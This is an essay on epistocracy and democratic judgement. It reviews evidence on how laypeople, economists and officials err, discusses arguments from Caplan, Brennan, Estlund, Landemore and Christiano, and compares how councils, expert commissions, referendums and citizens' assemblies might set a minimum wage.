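In a German study, laypeople on average underestimated support for higher school spending by much more than economics professors did. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, surveyed adults about public spending on schools, and 77% wanted it to rise. They then described the survey to 127 economics professors and about 1,000 other adults, and asked what share had wanted an increase. The professors' average answer was 65% and the other adults' was 47%.

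The adults were predicting what people like themselves would say, yet their average missed by 30 percentage points. With a thousand people, chance can't explain an error that large, so most of it must come from a mistake many of them shared, and surveying ten thousand would have produced much the same answer. The professors erred in the same direction, though by less, and those who specialised in education had little or no advantage.

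Grewenig and colleagues told a further group of adults that 78% favoured higher spending in a similar survey in 2019. Their average forecast rose only to 53%, although 78% would have been almost exactly right. Asked how they made their forecasts, 57% of the non-experts described intuition or gut feeling, while the professors more often reasoned from the facts they had. A small payment for accuracy also improved the non-experts' forecasts. These results suggest that people make some shared errors because they don't stop to think, though none of the changes closed the gap with the experts.

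### Caplan and the public's errors about economics

Some political scientists have hoped that voters' ignorance would cancel out, an idea known as the miracle of aggregation. If 90% of voters know nothing and vote at random, they split evenly, and the informed 10% decide the result. This fails if the uninformed lean even slightly the wrong way. If only 44% of them choose the right side, it loses with 49.6% of the vote, even if every informed voter supports it.

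In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan argued that the public is systematically biased, at least about economics. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions. The public worried more than the economists about foreign trade and immigration, saw less benefit in markets, was more likely to see labour-saving technology as a threat to jobs, and was more pessimistic about the economy's prospects. For instance, most of the public thought foreign aid spending was a major reason the economy was not doing better, but very few economists agreed.

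Economists are richer than most people and have safer jobs, so their views might reflect their interests. Caplan therefore estimated how members of the public would answer if they had a doctorate in economics but kept their own income, job security, party and other characteristics. The doctorate accounted for most of the gap between the public's answers and economists'. He concluded that the gap came from what economists know, and that voters hold on to pleasant or familiar errors because one vote almost never decides an election, so they lose nothing by being wrong.

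The adjustment can't rule out that people who already think like economists are more likely to study economics. Critics have also objected to treating economists as the standard. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that experts can share biases of their own, and left- and right-leaning economists give different estimates, which shows that political views matter in the profession. The economist Donald Wittman thought Caplan had underrated what voters can learn from parties, interest groups and rival candidates, all of whom gain by exposing one another's mistakes. A survey answer may also be a quick expression of mood. Americans answered questions about the economy more accurately when Bullock and colleagues paid them for accuracy.

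These objections are stronger on some subjects than on others. On trade, later research gave the public's worries some support. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American towns whose factories competed with Chinese imports lost jobs and wages after 2000, and recovered far more slowly than most economists had expected. The economists of 1996 were therefore too confident about how easily workers would adjust, though this doesn't prove that trade made the country poorer. The public's view of foreign aid is much harder to defend, because the cost is on record. Aid is about 1% of federal spending, but when pollsters ask Americans to estimate it, the average answer is usually around a quarter.

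## Whose judgement should govern collective choices?

Errors like the public's guesses about foreign aid can make it seem better to leave political questions to people who know more. In political philosophy, an epistocracy is any arrangement that gives more political power to people judged to know more. The American philosopher David Estlund coined the word from the Greek for knowledge. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English liberal, proposed giving everyone a vote and educated people several. Recent proposals include an exam for voters and a council of experts with the power to veto laws.

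The argument for epistocracy has four steps:

- Some answers to political questions are better than others.
- Some people know more about these questions than others do.
- People who know more judge political questions better.
- People who judge better should have more power.

According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, many democrats reply that political questions are matters of personal preference, with no better or worse answers. That is hard to believe when people share an aim. A minimum wage that destroys the jobs of the people it was meant to help is a bad policy by its supporters' own standards. The reply is more plausible when people agree on a policy's consequences but disagree about their value. If a higher minimum wage would raise pay for 100 workers but put one of them out of work, an economist has no special knowledge of whether that is worth it.

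Knowledge of many political facts is spread unevenly, contrary to what other democrats reply. American officials scored higher than the public on every factual question that Lee and colleagues asked. But knowledge varies a lot by subject, so a person who deserves a bigger say on tariffs may not deserve one on prisons. Tetlock's specialists forecast no better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders, and foreign-policy leaders badly misjudged public opinion.

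### Knowing more and judging better

The experiments on councillors, officials and judges are mainly evidence about whether people who know more judge better. In most of them, more able or better-trained people made fewer mistakes, but their politics shifted their answers about as much as politics shifted other people's. Judges deciding legal questions were the clearest exception.

How much a remaining bias matters depends on how people decide together. In the Danish elder-care experiment, 57% of the most committed councillors read an unwelcome table correctly, against 32% of comparable citizens, but both groups usually read a welcome one correctly. Suppose panels of 101 such people voted, and their mistakes were independent, as Condorcet assumed. The majority would be right this often:

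| | Everyone dislikes the result | Half like it, half dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 92% | almost always |
| Councillors who must justify their answer | 11% | almost always |
| Citizens | almost never | 96% |
| Citizens who must justify their answer | 27% | almost always |

The councillors' extra accuracy is valuable because it keeps them above 50%, where adding voters makes the majority more reliable. The justification requirement took them below 50%, where a large panel would usually choose the wrong supplier. Even without that requirement, a panel of citizens with mixed views would do slightly better than a panel of like-minded councillors. Real councillors follow their parties, so their majorities would be less predictable than these.

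Some critics of epistocracy claim that knowledgeable people are less rational. They often cite experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which the more knowledgeable half of participants were keener to look for arguments on their own side and put more effort into attacking the other side's. Gibbons (2022) replies in *Is Epistocracy Irrational* that these people were hardly experts. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge with 17 questions, such as what share of Congress can override a president's veto, and an Italian study used only three. Taber and Lodge also warned against assuming that the less knowledgeable half were fair-minded, since they may have lacked the motivation and ability to defend their views.

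Gibbons concedes that this leaves open whether real experts reason more fairly. The aid officials are closer to the people he has in mind. The economists among them read tables more accurately than their colleagues did, but their accuracy fell by about as much when the topic became political.

He suggests choosing members of a small expert council partly by testing how fairly they treat evidence against their own side. Testing millions of voters this way would cost too much. Testing council candidates would also be hard, because misreading one table does not prove that a person is biased, and candidates who want the job have good reason to act fair-minded during the test.

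### A right to competent decisions

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy without claiming that experts have a right to rule. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he describes three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, one relied on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and one convicted him because he was Muslim. Brennan thinks that no government should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a doctor who chose drugs by reading letters in alphabet soup would be acting wrongly even when she picked the right drug.

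From this Brennan derives a competence principle, under which nobody may take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Elections can lead to all of these, and people who voted the other way cannot opt out. He therefore thinks citizens are owed a competent electorate, and suggests an exam covering basic social science and the candidates.

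He accepts that the exam would be somewhat unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about what should be in it. But he considers it about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which already excludes some able 17-year-olds in most democracies. He thinks it is worse to enforce the verdicts of incompetent juries, which he sees as similar to universal suffrage.

The exam would deal with only one of his three bad juries. It could exclude people who know nothing, but someone can pass a test in economics and still vote out of wishful thinking or racism. The numerate partisans in the gun-control experiment would probably have passed easily. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* similarly argues that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision. Its remedy is sound political parties, which would let voters choose competently without knowing very much.

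The comparison with juries is also weaker than it looks. A court can easily question a few dozen potential jurors, and those it picks hear all the evidence together. A dismissed juror loses little, but a citizen who fails the exam must live under laws made by the people who passed.

Brennan admits that nobody knows whether the exam would improve government. Whichever party held power might write the questions to exclude its opponents' voters, and he suspects that the countries most in need of a good exam would run it worst. He proposes trying it first in one American state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire. The worry about parties is realistic, since Bram found politicians and citizens about equally willing to entrench their own side.

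Better-informed voters may not produce better government. In the formal models in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters*, politicians change their behaviour when voters do, so more information sometimes helps voters and sometimes harms them. For example, if voters learn how each councillor voted on the minimum wage but can't tell what effect the policy had, a councillor who privately expects job losses has a stronger reason to vote for the wage that voters favour.

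### Expertise and authority

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that they are entitled to more power. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they would not be legitimate bosses over everyone else. He says the same of economists. On his view, a claim to power has to be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including some who are mistaken.

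Brennan replies that he is only removing incompetent people from power, not making experts into bosses. That changes the reason for the exclusion, but the effect is the same, because the people who pass the exam end up with all the power.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) raises a further objection to Mill's proposal of extra votes for the educated. He grants that a good education helps people to govern wisely, but the educated might still govern worse than others if they also tended to have some damaging trait, such as being more racist. In the American South, literacy tests kept many poor Black citizens from voting, so the electorate lost what those citizens knew, even if reading improves a voter's judgement.

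Mill's supporters could give the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who then asks about religion and sexual orientation, and the organisers correct for those too. But they can't reliably measure hidden prejudice or correct for a trait nobody has thought of. Because it's reasonable to suspect that such a trait exists, Estlund concludes that the extra votes can't be justified to everyone.

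Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing voters by their observed competence will often create this problem. Suppose that uninformed voters who are not strong partisans choose the better policy 55% of the time, that knowledge raises this by 10 points, and that strong partisanship lowers it by 20. People often learn about politics because they care who wins, so suppose also that 80% of those who pass a knowledge exam are strong partisans, against 20% of those who fail. Those who pass would then choose the better policy 49% of the time and those who fail 51%, so the exam would select the worse voters even though knowledge improves each person's judgement.

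It is not known whether real numbers look like these. Estlund thinks he doesn't need to show that they do, because reasonable doubt is enough to defeat a claim to extra power. But the public may have hidden biases too, and a reasonable person could doubt that equal votes lead to wise decisions. Estlund accepts this and says his argument doesn't justify equal voting, which would need a different defence, such as fairness. His disagreement with Brennan therefore depends largely on whether equal power is the default and any departure from it needs special justification.

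Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that we must choose between democracy and epistocracy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts more capable people in charge, in a way that avoids Estlund's objections. Voters choose their representatives and can replace them, so nobody has to agree on an official test of wisdom. American officials fit this account only in part, because they were better informed than the public but no less divided.

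### The case for the many

Hélène Landemore defends democracy for the quality of its decisions, the same ground on which epistocrats attack it. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, inclusive group will usually decide better than a small group of its cleverest members, because it contains more ways of looking at a problem. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury gradually realises that it may be about to convict an innocent boy. One juror grew up in a slum and knows how people hold a switchblade. Another notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses. An intelligence test would not have selected jurors for these contributions, and nobody could have known beforehand that they would matter.

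An equation from the social scientist Scott Page, on whose work Landemore draws, shows how differences can help when people pool their estimates:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the group's average. Suppose a rise in the minimum wage would cost 2,000 jobs. Three economists with similar training estimate losses of 4,000, 4,000 and 7,000. An employer expects a loss of 11,000, a shop worker a loss of 2,000, and a union organiser a gain of 4,000. In thousands of jobs, squared, the results are:

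| | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Mixed group | 39 | 38 | 1 |

The members of the mixed group are individually much worse judges than the economists, but their average estimate is a loss of 3,000 jobs, while the economists' is 5,000. The mixed group does better because its errors lie on both sides of the truth. If the worker and the employer had both expected gains, as the organiser did, the group's errors would not have cancelled out, despite its diversity. Shared errors of this kind spoiled the German laypeople's forecasts about school spending.

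Landemore also relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Page, in which a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best ones. The theorem assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. That suits a puzzle such as the four cards, but people who want different things from a minimum wage won't agree on which solution is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little to do with diversity in the usual sense.

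A defender of epistocracy can accept most of this. Estlund points out that if discussion benefits from many perspectives, everyone could take part and the wisest could vote afterwards. The voters who passed Brennan's exam would number in the millions, so they could be diverse too. Landemore's best answer is probably that the exam would exclude the wrong people, since those who left school early are more likely both to fail it and to know what it's like to live on the minimum wage. Without votes, they would depend on the voters to listen to them.

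### Citizens set aims and experts find means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks democracies can use experts without handing them power. In *Deliberative Systems* (2012), he proposes that citizens choose the aims of government and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and researchers work out how to achieve them. Citizens learn about values and their own interests in everyday life, but few have time to learn the economics of labour markets. Christiano says citizens are still in charge as long as everyone else faithfully pursues their aims.

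Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, also argues for giving citizens equal power over the aims. He says that people's ideas of justice are biased towards their own interests because each person has limited experience. If some had more power than others, the interests of the rest would probably get less attention. No official test of moral wisdom could solve this, since people would disagree about the test for the same reasons.

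Politicians who don't understand economics still have to use it properly. Christiano relies on experts to rule out theories that almost no specialist accepts, leaving politicians free to choose among the others. If a party drafts a bill based on a discredited theory, its own economists can embarrass the colleagues who advised on the bill and warn the party's activists. Economists who support rival parties will be glad to point out the mistake too. Policy analysts and journalists then pass the criticism on in simpler language, so voters can hear that something is wrong without understanding the theory.

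The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija objected that citizens might choose the aims and never learn whether anyone was pursuing them. Christiano changed his view in response, and now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is working and that the same warnings can give them that confidence.

Aims and means are hard to separate in practice, though. Suppose the government is considering a 10% rise in the minimum wage, and citizens have decided that it is worth it if no more than 3 in every 100 minimum-wage workers lose their jobs. Economists who think employers respond weakly to such a rise expect 1 in 100 to lose their jobs, while those who think employers respond strongly expect 5. Both views pass the filter, so whoever picks the estimate decides the policy without changing the citizens' aim. Economists' politics partly predict their estimates, so a minister who wants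 the rise can choose economists who are likely to support it.

Christiano accepts that a politician may choose among respectable theories without good reasons, which leaves some arbitrariness. But motivated reasoning would make the choices far from random. Limiting politicians to respectable theories stops a party from relying on nonsense, but the party can still choose whichever respectable study suits it.

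People can also change their aims to suit a policy they already favour, as Danish councillors did with their priorities for schools. Citizens who say they care most about jobs might likewise start to emphasise pay when their party backs a higher minimum wage. Stating the acceptable trade-off between jobs and pay before anyone sees the estimates would make this harder.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) objects instead that Christiano's scheme limits what voters decide without limiting what the government may do, so other people choose the means, which include most of the detail of policy.

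### Burke's independent representative

Edmund Burke thought voters should choose their representative and leave the decisions to him. In a 1774 speech, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, he told the voters of Bristol that a representative should give great weight to their wishes and put their interests before his own, but should not sacrifice to them "his unbiassed opinion, his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience".

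Burke acted on this by taking positions on Irish trade that many of his constituents opposed. The editor of *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol* thinks he was probably right. By 1780 Burke could not win in Bristol, so he withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which let him keep his independence without winning over the voters.

Modern evidence gives Burke some support, since the Danish councillors lost their advantage over citizens when they had to justify their answers. If fear of looking inconsistent caused this, representatives who felt freer from their voters might judge better. But the councillors' opinions were quite biased even when they didn't have to justify them, and in Sweden the politicians with the most expertise were the quickest to dismiss voters who disagreed with them. Representatives who rely on their own judgement therefore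 still need others to point out their mistakes.

Christiano thinks legislators have to act as voters' delegates on aims but use their own judgement on means. This brings back the problem of telling aims from means.

### If everyone is biased

Even if the evidence shows that everyone is biased, some people's judgement can still deserve preference because bias can differ in degree, just as a clock that is a minute slow is more useful than one that is an hour slow.

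Some groups are more biased than others, as the contrast between judges and the public on legal questions shows. Bias also does more harm in groups that already make many mistakes. A 20-point political bias does little harm to a group that would otherwise be right 85% of the time, but it can push a group that would be right 60% of the time below 50%.

Errors in a group can cancel out when members are biased in opposite directions, but they add up when members are biased the same way. A council with equal numbers of committed supporters and opponents of private care homes can reach a sound majority even if every member is biased. An expert panel whose members all lean slightly the same way can't correct that bias by adding more people who share it. Gibbons notes that dogmatic scientists may even help science, since a few stubborn defenders can keep a good theory under consideration until better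 evidence arrives.

How soon someone notices an error and can reverse it also matters. Suppose a commission sets the minimum wage 40p an hour too low but corrects it after a year, while a referendum sets it only 15p too low but leaves it there for ten years. A full-time worker with 1,800 paid hours a year loses £720 under the commission and £2,700 under the referendum.

It does not follow that we should always obey the least biased person. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only by making up for the shortcomings of the person who obeys, so it is not justified if obeying exposes her to very similar problems. A citizen who defers to a partisan economist may be replacing her own wishful thinking with his. She still gains if he knows far more than she does and she can tell when he is wrong.

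### Setting a minimum wage

Governments have set minimum wages through elected councils, commissions and referendums. Citizens' assemblies have mostly considered constitutional and moral questions, so predicting how an assembly would set a minimum wage is partly guesswork.

Seattle's city council voted unanimously in 2014 to raise the minimum wage to $15 in stages. Three years later, researchers at the University of Washington found that the latest rise had cut low-paid workers' hours so much that their average earnings fell. A team at Berkeley found that restaurant workers' pay had risen without job losses. The teams studied different workers, so both could have been right. According to *Seattle Weekly*, the mayor's office had seen a draft of the unfavourable study and shared it with the Berkeley team, which then published first. Elected officials can look for evidence that suits them even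 when their critics do everything Christiano hopes for, but here the critics and the press made sure the public heard about both studies.

An independent commission should make fewer mistakes about the size of a minimum wage's effects. Economists have found that independent central banks tend to keep inflation lower, and the economist Garett Jones argues for delegating decisions that depend more on facts than on values. The minimum wage fits this rule less well than inflation does, because every increase takes money from employers or customers and gives it to workers. A commission made up only of economists would also share any leaning common in the profession. Britain's Low Pay Commission therefore includes union and employer representatives as well as independent members, and it publishes its evidence every year.

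A referendum gives the low-paid the same vote as their employers and doesn't require them to trust a politician. It also combines aims and means in one question, usually about a single figure. In 2014, 76% of Swiss voters rejected a national minimum wage of 22 francs an hour. Some may have opposed any legal minimum and others only that one, and the result doesn't show how many held each view. Voters don't always follow their parties. In 2020, 61% of Florida's voters approved a gradual rise to $15 on the same day that the state voted for Donald Trump. But if most voters share a false belief about how employers respond to a minimum wage, a high turnout won't correct it.

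Members of a citizens' assembly would have time to hear from economists who disagree with each other and from low-paid workers describing their lives, and they would not face re-election. But the organisers would choose the speakers and write the briefing, which could influence members as much as the choice of research seems to have influenced American officials' views on rent control.

An assembly's reasoning also has to reach everyone who wasn't there. In *Deliberative Systems*, Jane Mansbridge and colleagues compare two Canadian assemblies whose proposals for new voting systems went to referendums. In British Columbia, where newspapers spent more time explaining how the assembly had worked, 58% of voters supported its proposal, compared with 37% in Ontario. The proposals and campaigns differed in other ways, so the coverage may explain only part of the gap.

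The four arrangements would tend to fail in different ways:

| | Errors its members may share | Who might notice | When the wage could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Those of the majority party | Opposition, press, employers and workers | At the next vote or after an election |
| Expert commission | Those of the profession, or of whoever appoints it | Other economists, unions and employers | At the next regular review |
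| Referendum | Common public misconceptions | Researchers and campaigners | At another referendum, perhaps years later |
| Citizens' assembly | Those in the briefing and the choice of speakers | Excluded experts and the press | When another body acts, since the assembly disbands |

On these tests a mixed commission with yearly reviews does best at estimating effects and correcting mistakes, but that does not entitle it to decide how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth. Britain divides the work roughly as Christiano suggests. Ministers set the target of raising the minimum wage to two-thirds of typical hourly pay by 2024, the commission recommended a rate each year, and ministers made the final decision.

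Even then, disagreements about values can reappear inside the commission. In 2023, the chair of Germany's minimum wage commission voted with the employers' representatives for a small rise, over the unions' objections. Both sides knew the same figures, so more expertise would probably not have settled their disagreement. The year before, the German parliament had bypassed the commission and raised the minimum to €12. Because parliament kept that power, voters who disliked the commission's decision could still press for a different one.
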